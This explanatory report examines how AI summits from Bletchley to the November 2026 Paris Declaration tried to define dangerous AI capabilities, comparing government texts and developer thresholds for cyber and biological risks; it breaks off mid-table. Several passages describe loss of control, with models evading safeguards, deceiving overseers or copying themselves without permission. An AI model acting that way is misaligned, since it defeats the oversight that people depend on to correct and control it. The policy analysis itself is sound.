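# Summit diplomacy and shared definitions of dangerous AI capabilities

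## What would it mean for states to share a definition of a dangerous AI capability?

At an AI summit, heads of government or their ministers, often alongside company executives and researchers, discuss how to develop artificial intelligence and limit its harms. The United Kingdom hosted the first at Bletchley Park in 2023. Summits usually end with a declaration of what the participants agree on. Several declarations deal with dangerous capabilities, which are things a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misuses the model or nobody controls it. If states shared a definition of such a capability, officials in different countries could examine the same model and agree on whether it had that capability. How close a declaration can bring them to such agreement depends on its legal force and how detailed it is.

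### Declarations and treaties

InforMEA, a United Nations portal on environmental treaties, defines a declaration as a formal statement of aspirations issued by a meeting, and classes it as non-binding. A treaty is binding, and the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines it as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, doubtful cases depend on whether the parties intended to create legal rights and duties. For example, the 1984 Joint Declaration between the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a treaty, but the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment is not. Many treaties also need ratification, the formal step by which a state consents to the obligations.

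Lawyers call the weaker kind of text a non-binding agreement, or soft law. The International Law Commission, the UN body that works on codifying international law, is now drafting guidance on it. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented the drafting committee's definition, a written agreement that "as such" creates no rights or obligations under international law. The committee included "as such" because a non-binding text may still have consequences. Lawyers can cite it when they interpret an existing treaty, and it can have binding effects under a participant's domestic law. Otherwise its force is "political or moral", in the words of the Department of Justice Canada. A government that ignores a declaration may damage its reputation, but it breaks no international obligation.

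The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Government of the Netherlands, is a recent example. Nine heads of state or government and nine companies signed it in Paris on 9 November 2026. It uses the word "commit" throughout, but companies signed alongside governments and the text has no provision for ratification, which suggests that the signatories did not intend it as a treaty.

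### Frontier models and the capabilities of concern

Summit texts on severe risks mostly concern frontier models. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, use the British government's definition, which covers highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. The models that qualify change as the technology improves. GPT-4 qualified in 2024 but would not today. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference with contributors from several countries, also defines the frontier by capability. It includes agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools, and robots built on frontier models. Including agents matters for testing, because a model with tools can do things that the same model cannot do without them.

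One of the four capabilities that come up most often is help with chemical and biological weapons. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers recognised a severe risk if a model could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making, acquiring or using these weapons. Many later texts add radiological and nuclear weapons and use the abbreviation CBRN. The test is uplift, the extra ability a person gains from the model compared with the tools already available. For example, a model gives little uplift if it only repeats a textbook the person already owns.

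Cyberattack is the capability with the longest record of misuse. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts two cases that the AI company Anthropic investigated in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skill used a coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations within a month. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group had by November run an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

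Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop it. The Seoul ministers had in mind models that get round safeguards, deceive their overseers, or copy and adapt themselves without permission. This can happen without a malicious user. The danger depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do, which is why the ministers wrote of a "capability or propensity" to evade oversight. Testing only what a model can do would miss its propensity to do it.

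Automated AI research is the least direct danger of the four. It harms nobody in itself, but it could speed up the arrival of the other three capabilities and leave less time to prepare. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned a UN Security Council meeting in September 2026 of a loss of control if capabilities outpace developers' ability to control them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one threshold for this capability, the ability to replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Governments have been slower to take up automated AI research, and neither the Seoul ministers nor the Paris signatories named it.

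### Four levels of agreement

When two governments announce that they agree about a dangerous capability, they may have settled a great deal or almost nothing, depending on which of four levels their agreement reaches.

| Level of agreement | What the states settle | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a concern | Which subject worries them | AI could make cyberattacks more dangerous |
| Describing a capability in words | What a model would have to be able to do | A model can break into a well-defended company network without human help |
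| Fixing a test with a pass mark | How to find out, and which score counts | The model takes over a specified simulated network in at least five of ten attempts |
| Attaching a consequence | What someone must do at that score | The developer holds back the model until a regulator has checked its safeguards |

A "pass" here is bad news, since it shows that the model has the dangerous ability.

Two governments could sign a declaration that names misuse of AI for cyberattack as a danger, as the nine governments did in Paris. They would agree completely, but neither could use the text to decide whether a particular model is dangerous.

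They then try to describe the capability and find that they fear different things. Government A worries about amateurs, so it proposes wording close to Amazon's, under which a model counts as dangerous if it gives a moderately skilled person material help in finding and exploiting valuable software flaws. Government B worries about models that attack on their own, and prefers wording close to OpenAI's, which describes automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets". (Jackson and colleagues collected both companies' wordings.) A model that coaches a student well but fails when it works alone is dangerous under A's wording and acceptable under B's.

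Suppose Government A adopts B's wording, and both governments build the same simulated network and give each model ten attempts at it. Government A counts a model as capable if any attempt succeeds, because a real attacker needs only one way in. Government B requires at least five successes, because it regards an occasional success as luck. If a model succeeds one time in five on average, and each attempt is independent, it has about an 89 per cent chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of meeting A's threshold and about a 3 per cent chance of meeting B's. The two governments would very probably publish opposite verdicts on the same model without either making a mistake. They could also reach opposite verdicts because of differences in elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, if A's testers gave the model better tools than B's did.

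States that agree on a common score can still respond to it differently. Koessler and colleagues list several responses to a crossed threshold, including notifying the company's board or the regulator, running further tests, and letting the regulator veto the release. If A chooses the veto and B the notification, a model that succeeds six times out of ten may go on sale in B while A blocks it. Since an attacker in B can reach computers in A, A's stricter rule only partly protects its citizens.

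States need not climb these levels in order. The European Union attaches legal duties to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, so it has a consequence without a common capability test. The ministers in Seoul aimed for the middle two levels, planning to define dangerous capabilities and identify thresholds. As of January 2026, Jackson and colleagues found no authoritative and universally accepted set of these.

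### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

The word "threshold" is also ambiguous, because governments and companies use it for set levels of compute, of capability and of risk. Koessler and colleagues drew this distinction and argue that each kind of threshold serves a different purpose.

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation used as a rough substitute for measuring capability. The EU sets its threshold at 10²⁵ operations, or ten trillion trillion. A US executive order, since revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶. The great advantage of a compute threshold is that a developer can calculate the figure before training begins, so a regulator knows which models to watch before they exist. Its weakness is that training computation is a poor guide to what the finished model can do. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains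 that better data and new model designs can raise capability with no extra computation. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given capability, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, call the measure coarse for this reason. Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter.

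A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a developer or government must act. A model's ability is more closely related to harm than computation is, and testers can measure it much more reliably than they can estimate risk. But harm also depends on how many people want to carry out an attack, their skill, their access to the model and society's defences.

A risk threshold is a level of expected harm, combining likelihood and severity, that someone judges unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. Other industries already use specific figures. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit addresses what the public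 cares about and lets a regulator treat cyber and biological dangers consistently. But nobody can yet estimate the risks of frontier AI with much confidence, because there have been few incidents and the relevant knowledge is divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points. This had improved little by 2026, when *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in such estimates.

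Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk to set capability thresholds. A company or regulator first decides the most risk it will accept. It then traces how a model's capabilities could lead to harm and looks for the capability level at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, which guides day-to-day decisions.

Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on risk is sensible for a single regulator but awkward for a group of states, because the same limit can produce different thresholds. If hospitals in one country run old, unpatched software and hospitals in another do not, the same model creates more risk in the first country, so the same risk limit produces a stricter capability threshold there. States that wanted a common capability threshold would have to accept different levels of risk.

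States may not agree on how much risk is acceptable anyway. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of older industries in which the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, a factor of 100,000. Regulators' limits on the risk of death to an individual vary much less. Many use one in a million per year, and most seem to have borrowed their limits from other industries or countries. This evidence suggests that a common capability threshold would be easier to reach than a common risk threshold, and that states might reach one by copying each other as well as by negotiating.

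Official statements often conflate risk thresholds with model capabilities. The UK government's press release on the Seoul summit, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, announced "shared risk thresholds" and then described model capabilities.

### Why governments might want common definitions, and why they might not

The most practical reason for states to share a definition is that they could use each other's tests. Most of the 24 countries in the World Internet Conference assessment had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation. A country without a strong testing body gains a lot from another country's results if both define the capability the same way. The signatories of the Paris Declaration agreed to publish non-sensitive findings from their evaluations in a standardised format to make them comparable.

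Warnings also depend on common terms. An official who hears that a model abroad has caused a "serious control incident" needs to know whether the sender means a failed test or a system that has escaped control. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked the September meeting for a common definition of AI incidents, Xinhua reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked for common standards for measuring capabilities. There is little to build on, since fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

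The third attraction of a shared definition is that it could ease competitive pressure. Koessler and colleagues describe how a company might act recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to. Governments that host those companies face a similar temptation to relax their rules. A common threshold could weaken that temptation, but only if the states also agreed on what to do when a model crossed it and believed that the others would do it.

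Secrecy, however, makes a shared definition harder to reach. A good cyber threshold depends on knowing which defences are weak and what hostile groups can do, and governments guard that knowledge closely. People seeking biological weapons might learn from a detailed test of whether AI can help build them. The Paris signatories limited their promise to non-sensitive findings, so the results most relevant to the worst dangers may stay private.

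States also seek advantage. Many run cyber operations and would resist a definition that restricted the tools they use. Governments with leading AI companies may favour a threshold above those companies' current models, while governments whose companies trail may prefer a lower one. Military uses would make agreement harder, and the World Internet Conference's writing group left them out of its report.

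Non-binding agreements also leave governments free to change course. AALCO, an organisation of Asian and African states that deals with international law, describes the general difficulty with such agreements as balancing legal certainty against flexibility. Flexibility is useful here because a test that the best models fail one year may be trivial for them the next, and governments can revise a declaration without another round of ratification. They can also abandon it when it begins to cost their own companies money. A government will sign more readily if it can leave without legal penalty, but its signature then gives other governments less reason to restrain their own developers.

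## What have AI summits agreed about dangerous capabilities?

Governments have held four summits in the series that began at Bletchley Park. France also convened a separate meeting in Paris in November 2026, which produced a declaration. Ministers came closest to a shared definition in Seoul in 2024, when they planned to identify thresholds. The next two summits turned to investment and access, and the November meeting returned to dangerous capabilities with far fewer countries. The table shows where each text falls on the four levels of agreement.

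| Meeting | Who signed | Who stayed out | Capabilities named | Level reached | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No leading AI power | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology; problems of control; disinformation | Naming a concern | A scientific report and further summits |
| Seoul (ministers), May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including the US | China | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons; evading human oversight | Describing a capability, in loose terms | Proposals on thresholds before the Paris summit |
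| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China and India | US, UK | None | None | Work on public-interest AI, energy and jobs |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organisations, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power | None | None | Voluntary platforms for sharing tools and uses of AI |
| Paris, 9 November 2026 | Nine countries and nine companies, on the later of two lists | US, China, EU; Google, Meta | Misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains; loss of control | Naming a concern, with a promise of common tests | A common evaluation framework and a public repository, without dates |

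### Bletchley, November 2023

Both the United States and China supported *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), but no later summit text on dangerous capabilities has had the support of both. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union endorsed it, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The signatories were "especially concerned" about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models making disinformation worse. They also distinguished deliberate misuse from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which is roughly what later texts call loss of control.

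These are subjects of concern rather than descriptions of abilities. The declaration also leaves countries free to classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", so two signatories could put the same model in different categories without contradicting it. This probably made it easier for the United States and China to endorse the same document.

Some participants wanted to go much further. The British government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records a suggestion that governments should presume models that met certain capability thresholds were dangerous until proven safe, and make them pass through "gates" before release. This would have been agreement at the fourth level, with a consequence attached to a test. Another suggestion was that governments could limit how often a model may fail or surprise people, measured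 in a way that others could reproduce. Participants agreed that the world needed common safety standards and that these should be scientifically measurable. The hosts put all of this on a list of more ambitious policies for future summits, and did not record who had supported or opposed each one.

The immediate follow-up was more modest. Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair a report on the state of the science, with advisers from the participating countries, and launched an AI Safety Institute to test models. On the summit's second day, a smaller group agreed on a plan for testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement on that session, lists ten countries and the EU alongside companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The governments planned to work towards shared testing methods and to develop shared standards "in due course". They also planned to share results,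 where safe, with other countries where a company would deploy the model. China had joined in naming the dangers at the summit but was not part of this group.

### Seoul, May 2024

The governments at the Seoul summit agreed on three texts, which the Australian government published together as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). On 21 May, leaders of the same ten countries and the EU signed a declaration and an annex on safety science, in which they said they aimed to link their research and testing in an international network. The next day, ministers from a larger group signed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which contains the pledge on thresholds.

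The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds at which the level of risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations", and to define the capabilities that could pose such risks. In the terms used by Koessler and colleagues, the first task calls for a risk threshold and the second for the definitions needed to set a capability threshold.

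The phrase "absent appropriate mitigations" means that tests should measure how dangerous a model would be without its safeguards, so a developer could not bring a model under the threshold merely by training it to refuse dangerous requests. This is a sensible starting point, because users sometimes get round refusals. But such a threshold only establishes when safeguards become necessary. The ministers would have needed a further agreement on how strong the safeguards must be.

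The pledge is weak. The ministers "plan to collaborate", with "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the AI Action Summit in France. A government could meet those terms by helping to draft proposals that ministers then discussed and rejected. The ministers also did not write that every country would apply the same thresholds, and elsewhere in the statement they referred to frameworks for managing risk in "our respective jurisdictions". The UK government called the thresholds "shared" in its press release. That went beyond what the ministers had signed, but it was a fair reading of what they hoped for, since there would be little reason to identify thresholds together and then use different ones.

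The statement sets a deadline for the proposals on thresholds, but the ministers did not appoint a chair or a body to draft them. The statement is more practical about testing. The ministers expected their AI safety institutes to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines.

#### The examples of severe risk

The statement gives two examples of capabilities that could pose severe risks, both more specific than anything in the Bletchley text. The first is the ability to "meaningfully assist" non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons, including the means of delivering them. By restricting the example to non-state actors, the ministers avoided the question of what governments themselves might do with AI, and could tie the example to duties that many states already have under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Biological Weapons Convention and UN Security Council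 Resolution 1540.

Most of the difficulty lies in the word "meaningfully". It implies a judgement about uplift, but the ministers did not settle whom the model must help, what tools that person would otherwise have, or how large the improvement must be. If a model saved a trained chemist a week of reading but gave a beginner no practical help, one government could call this meaningful and another could dismiss it, and both readings would be consistent with the statement.

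The second example is a capability or propensity to evade human oversight, such as through deception. The ministers acknowledged that they needed more empirical data on models with highly advanced agentic capabilities. Again, the description would help officials decide what to test, but not how to judge a borderline result. A model that deceives its overseer once in a thousand trials has some propensity to deceive, but the statement gives no rate at which this becomes severe.

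The ministers' examples omit cyberattack, although the Bletchley signatories had named cybersecurity as one of their two main concerns six months earlier. The ministers did not explain why. The examples are only illustrations, so a later proposal could have added cyberattack, but the omission left governments without agreed wording for a capability that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using by 2025.

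#### China's absence

Representatives of China's government, companies and academia attended the Seoul summit in person. According to the UK government, China joined the AI safety discussions on the day the ministers signed, including those about work to be done before the summit in France, but it is not among the signatories. In its press release, the UK government said it hoped for continued engagement but did not explain why China had not signed. Brazil and Ireland, which had also endorsed the Bletchley text, did not sign individually either, while Mexico and New Zealand did.

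China's absence limited what the pledge could achieve. Even if the other governments had set a threshold on time, it would not have covered companies in China, which had the strongest rival AI industry, and American companies could have argued that it put them at a disadvantage. China's absence also made agreement look easier than it was, because the signatories had not had to find wording that both the United States and China would accept.

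### The companies' own thresholds

On the first day in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a parallel set of promises by developers. AGORA's archived copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists sixteen companies. They include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Zhipu.ai, a Chinese developer, also signed, pledging to set thresholds although China's government had not. Four more companies joined later, including the chipmaker Nvidia.

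Each company promised that by the Paris summit it would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks. The framework had to set out thresholds at which those risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", and explain how the company had chosen them, with examples. The company would monitor how close its models were to a threshold, describe the safeguards that would keep risk below it, and follow a stated procedure if a model reached it. "In the extreme", a company that could not bring the risk below the threshold would not develop or deploy the model.

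On paper this reaches the fourth level, since crossing a threshold has a consequence, but each company sets its own thresholds. It may define them by the model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or a mixture of these. The only general condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached them. If Company A promises to act when a model helps a novice make a pathogen, and Company B promises to act when it expects a certain number of deaths, both comply, but an outsider could not tell which company was stricter.

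Under the commitments, thresholds should reflect input from "trusted actors", including the company's home government "as appropriate", and should align with relevant international agreements to which that government is a party. But the companies' frameworks and the ministers' proposals were due by the same summit, so a company that waited for the governments' proposals would have missed its own deadline. In the UK government press release, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, described two separate efforts, in which companies would establish levels of risk "beyond which they won't release their models" and countries would set the thresholds "where risks become severe". Neither text explains how the two sets of thresholds would relate to each other.

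### What governments had delivered by February 2025

When leaders met in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, nine months after Seoul, several of the promised measures were in place. Bengio's group had published the full scientific report in January. The network of government testing bodies had first met in San Francisco in November 2024, where members presented a joint testing exercise and a statement on how to assess risk. Several companies had also published frameworks that set their own thresholds.

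The final statement in Paris, on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, contains no threshold and describes no dangerous capability. It praises the work done at Bletchley and Seoul and notes the voluntary commitments launched there, but does not take up the ministers' plan for thresholds or set a new date for it.

The scientific report was meant to summarise evidence for governments and, by design, made no policy recommendations, so it could not set a threshold for dangerous capabilities. A report can establish that a model gives better advice on a laboratory procedure than a search engine does, but someone with political authority still has to decide how large an improvement is unacceptable.

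About sixty countries and international bodies, including China and India, signed the Paris statement, which did not cover severe risks. The United States and Britain, the two countries that had done most to put those risks on the agenda, refused to sign. Britain complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Nine months earlier, the US and Britain had signed a text on severe risks that China did not join.

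### Why the agenda moved towards investment

The change of government in Washington is the most obvious cause. President Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit and revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day. His vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned Europeans against excessive regulation. A common threshold would have had little effect without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

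France also had its own reasons, since it had a national champion in Mistral AI and wanted to show that Europe could compete. President Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion across the EU. The hosts called the meeting an "Action" summit, rather than a "Safety" summit as Bletchley had been, and gave most of the programme to public-interest uses, jobs, culture and energy.

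Many other countries had wanted a broader agenda from the start. The *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* shows that participants disagreed about which risks to put first, and that many pressed for attention to developing countries' limited access to the technology. The Seoul ministers gave safety one of three chapters in their statement and devoted the others to innovation and inclusivity. A country without a frontier developer gains little from a threshold for when such a developer must stop, and more, at least in the short run, from access to computing power and training for its workers.

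None of this fully explains the missing proposals. The Biden administration, which had signed the Seoul statement, stayed in office for eight of the nine months before the summit. Governments could have published a draft in that time, even if the next administration would disown it. Their failure to do so suggests that the pledge itself was weak, because it had no drafting body and no agreed way to measure risk or uplift. Political change in Washington probably ended an effort that was already behind schedule.

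### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the fourth summit and presented it as the first in the global South. Its declaration drew the widest support of any in the series. When the Indian government released the text on 21 February 2026, it counted 88 endorsers, including both countries and international organisations. Press reports differ partly because some treat all 88 as countries. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration, the first summit text since Bletchley that all three have supported.

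The signatories could agree because the declaration requires very little of them on severe risks. It concentrates on spreading access to AI, economic growth, skills and science. Its passage on secure and trusted AI encourages voluntary measures and the sharing of tools and benchmarks, but does not identify any capability that a model should not have. The signatories also did not revive the Seoul plan.

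The companies' promises changed in the same way. In Seoul they had pledged to set thresholds for intolerable risk. In New Delhi a group of international and Indian developers voluntarily committed to publish anonymised, aggregated insights into how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. They also committed to improve the evaluation of models in different languages and cultural settings.

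The second commitment is somewhat relevant to safety, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in a language with less training data. The Seoul ministers had made a related request for testing methods that account for cultural and linguistic diversity. But a company can keep this promise by checking whether its model gives accurate farming advice in Tamil, without finding out whether the model can help someone make a nerve agent or deciding what to do if it can.

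### The Paris Declaration, November 2026

Political interest in severe risks revived in 2026. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than twenty countries had called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems on 21 September, and that France had not signed. This is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris Declaration cites among its foundations, along with the UN Security Council meeting held two days later. By November, France was leading its own initiative.

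The meeting took place at the Élysée Palace on 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that around 50 people took part, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic and the president of Microsoft. The meeting was much smaller than the earlier summits and was not part of the same series.

The signatories committed to "a common framework for the evaluation and risk management of frontier models", supported by common technical standards, tools and methods that would keep pace with the models. The declaration names misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains, and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The declaration therefore restores cyber misuse and adds radiological and nuclear weapons to the chemical and biological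 ones. But its wording is less precise than Seoul's. It lists domains, as at Bletchley, and does not try to describe what a model would have to be able to do to count as dangerous, as the ministers at Seoul did.

More practically, the signatories agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standardised format and to create a shared public repository. It could hold benchmarking tools, risk assessments, stress-test results, and protocols for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The signatories expect the network that grew out of the Seoul summit, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to help make methods and results comparable across regions.

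A standard format for reporting test results would be an improvement. If Canada reported that a model broke into a simulated network in three attempts out of ten, and Japan reported one in ten, a common format could show that the Canadian testers had allowed the model twice as much time. Officials could then rerun the test on equal terms, but they would still not know from the format whether three successes were too many. The declaration's full text, published by the Government of the Netherlands, does not contain the word "threshold", and Stanciuc noted the absence of shared risk limits. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

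Each country still decides the consequences. Developers must comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, so a model could meet the standard in one signatory's territory and breach it in another's. Developers also accepted some duties that apply everywhere. They will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, support independent evaluation where this is appropriate and proportionate, and build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use. Including internal use matters because a model can escape control inside the company that built it before release. The Seoul ministers' promise of national frameworks covered only commercially or publicly available models.

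On warnings, the signatories saw value in aligning how they classify incidents and in sharing information about serious cyber and control incidents. They agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

The published versions of the Paris call differ. In the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories seek immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds "verification" to that list, as does the Dutch version. Verification usually means checking that others have done what they promised, and it would be essential for a common threshold. The signatories do not explain in the text who would do the checking or how.

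The lists of signatories differ as well. The Canadian page lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups. According to that page, the statement remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch page, published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the civil society groups and the Japanese company Sakana AI.

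Even the longer list of countries has large gaps. The United States did not sign, although its treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Stanciuc reported that China, Google and Meta did not sign either. Only five of the 27 countries behind the Seoul Ministerial Statement are on the Dutch list: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. Five of the sixteen companies that first made the Seoul commitments signed in Paris: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

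Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI accepted a common evaluation framework that the US government has not endorsed. Most of the governments that did endorse it have no frontier developer to regulate. They can still test models that foreign companies offer in their countries and publish the results, but they would need the cooperation of the companies or the US government to get access to a model before its release. The declaration sets no deadline for creating the framework and, like the Seoul statement, does not assign anyone to write it.

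## How do the definitions now in use differ?

Because no summit has fixed a threshold for a dangerous capability, developers have written most of the definitions now in use. The European Union, California and New York require developers to set their own thresholds. China's government lists similar dangers in its guidance, but a research laboratory and a social enterprise wrote the closest Chinese equivalent to a developer's threshold.

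### What developers have published

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve developers' policies in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and nine specified when or how often the developer would run tests. Eight gave conditions for halting development, and seven committed the developer to thoroughly eliciting a model's capabilities during testing.

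Cohere, Naver and Nvidia had no capability thresholds. Cohere's policy focuses on dangers such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, and is the only one of the twelve that does not cover chemical or biological weapons.

Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that METR examined. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to delay a model that could largely automate AI research if the company has a significant lead, or if all its competitors can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk. In other situations it may pause but has not promised to. Anthropic has issued nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026, so a government that copied the wording would soon have an outdated text.

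### What governments require

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers that follow it can use it to show compliance with binding duties under the AI Act. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) lists the code's four main risks: CBRN attacks, loss of control, sophisticated cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer must define tiers of model capability. The developer chooses what the tiers contain, but they must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not yet reached.

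California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, has a similar requirement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that both laws define catastrophic risk as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies how much harm counts as catastrophic, but not which capabilities could cause it.

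China's main official text on severe risks is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and the country's computer emergency response team updated in September 2025. The non-binding framework covers the spread of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber weapons as well as loss of human control. It grades risks by the setting and scale of a model's use and by the model's level of intelligence. Providers of AI services to the public must also pass a security assessment before release, but the criteria mostly concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese regulation is mainly aimed at these harms rather than at catastrophes, and they urge regulators to require capability thresholds.

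In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with two kinds of thresholds. "Yellow lines" are early warnings that a model needs more protection and oversight. "Red lines" mark unacceptable risk, and a model that crosses one may face restrictions on further development or release. The framework is a template for developers to adopt, so its lines have no official force.

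### The wording on cyberattack

In these definitions, a zero-day is a software flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about, and an exploit is a working method of attacking through a flaw. The table takes OpenAI's wording from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 of its framework (September 2025). Jackson and colleagues collected the texts from Microsoft and Meta.

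| Text | Cyber wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Automates whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or finds and exploits operationally relevant flaws automatically | What the model can do |
| OpenAI, Critical | Develops working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a high-level goal | What the model can do |
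| Google DeepMind | Gives enough uplift with high-impact attacks for "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Added harm, compared with a world without generative AI |
| Anthropic | No cyber threshold in its voluntary policy | – |
| Microsoft, Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major flaws, or enables a well-resourced expert to use new strategies against hardened targets | Help to an attacker of a given skill |
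| Meta | Breaks into a fully patched corporate network from start to finish, or exploits critical zero-days in popular software before defenders can find and patch them | An outcome, and the abilities needed to cause it |
| California and New York | Cyberattack as a source of catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| EU code | Sophisticated cyberattacks, with tiers that the developer sets | A category of risk |
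| China's official framework | The spread of cyber weapons | A category of risk |

The companies also differ in how precisely they describe a dangerous model. Magic, a small American developer, gives figures, such as cutting a malicious expert's cost of finding new zero-days at least tenfold. G42's threshold is much broader, covering powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets" that could cause critical damage, so a model could cross it without defeating any serious defences. As of January 2026, xAI had not set a cyber threshold and relied on training its models to refuse.

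Chinese practice may be closer to the American companies' wording than the official texts suggest. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, tested fifteen models that write code and rated two high risk. According to Zhang and colleagues, one of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could generate complete attack code. This concern about uplift to novices is similar to the one behind Microsoft's threshold.

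### The wording on biological weapons

The biological definitions resemble each other more closely. Most specify who the AI would help and what those people could then make, so they can be compared more directly.

| Text | Who gets the help | What they could do | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
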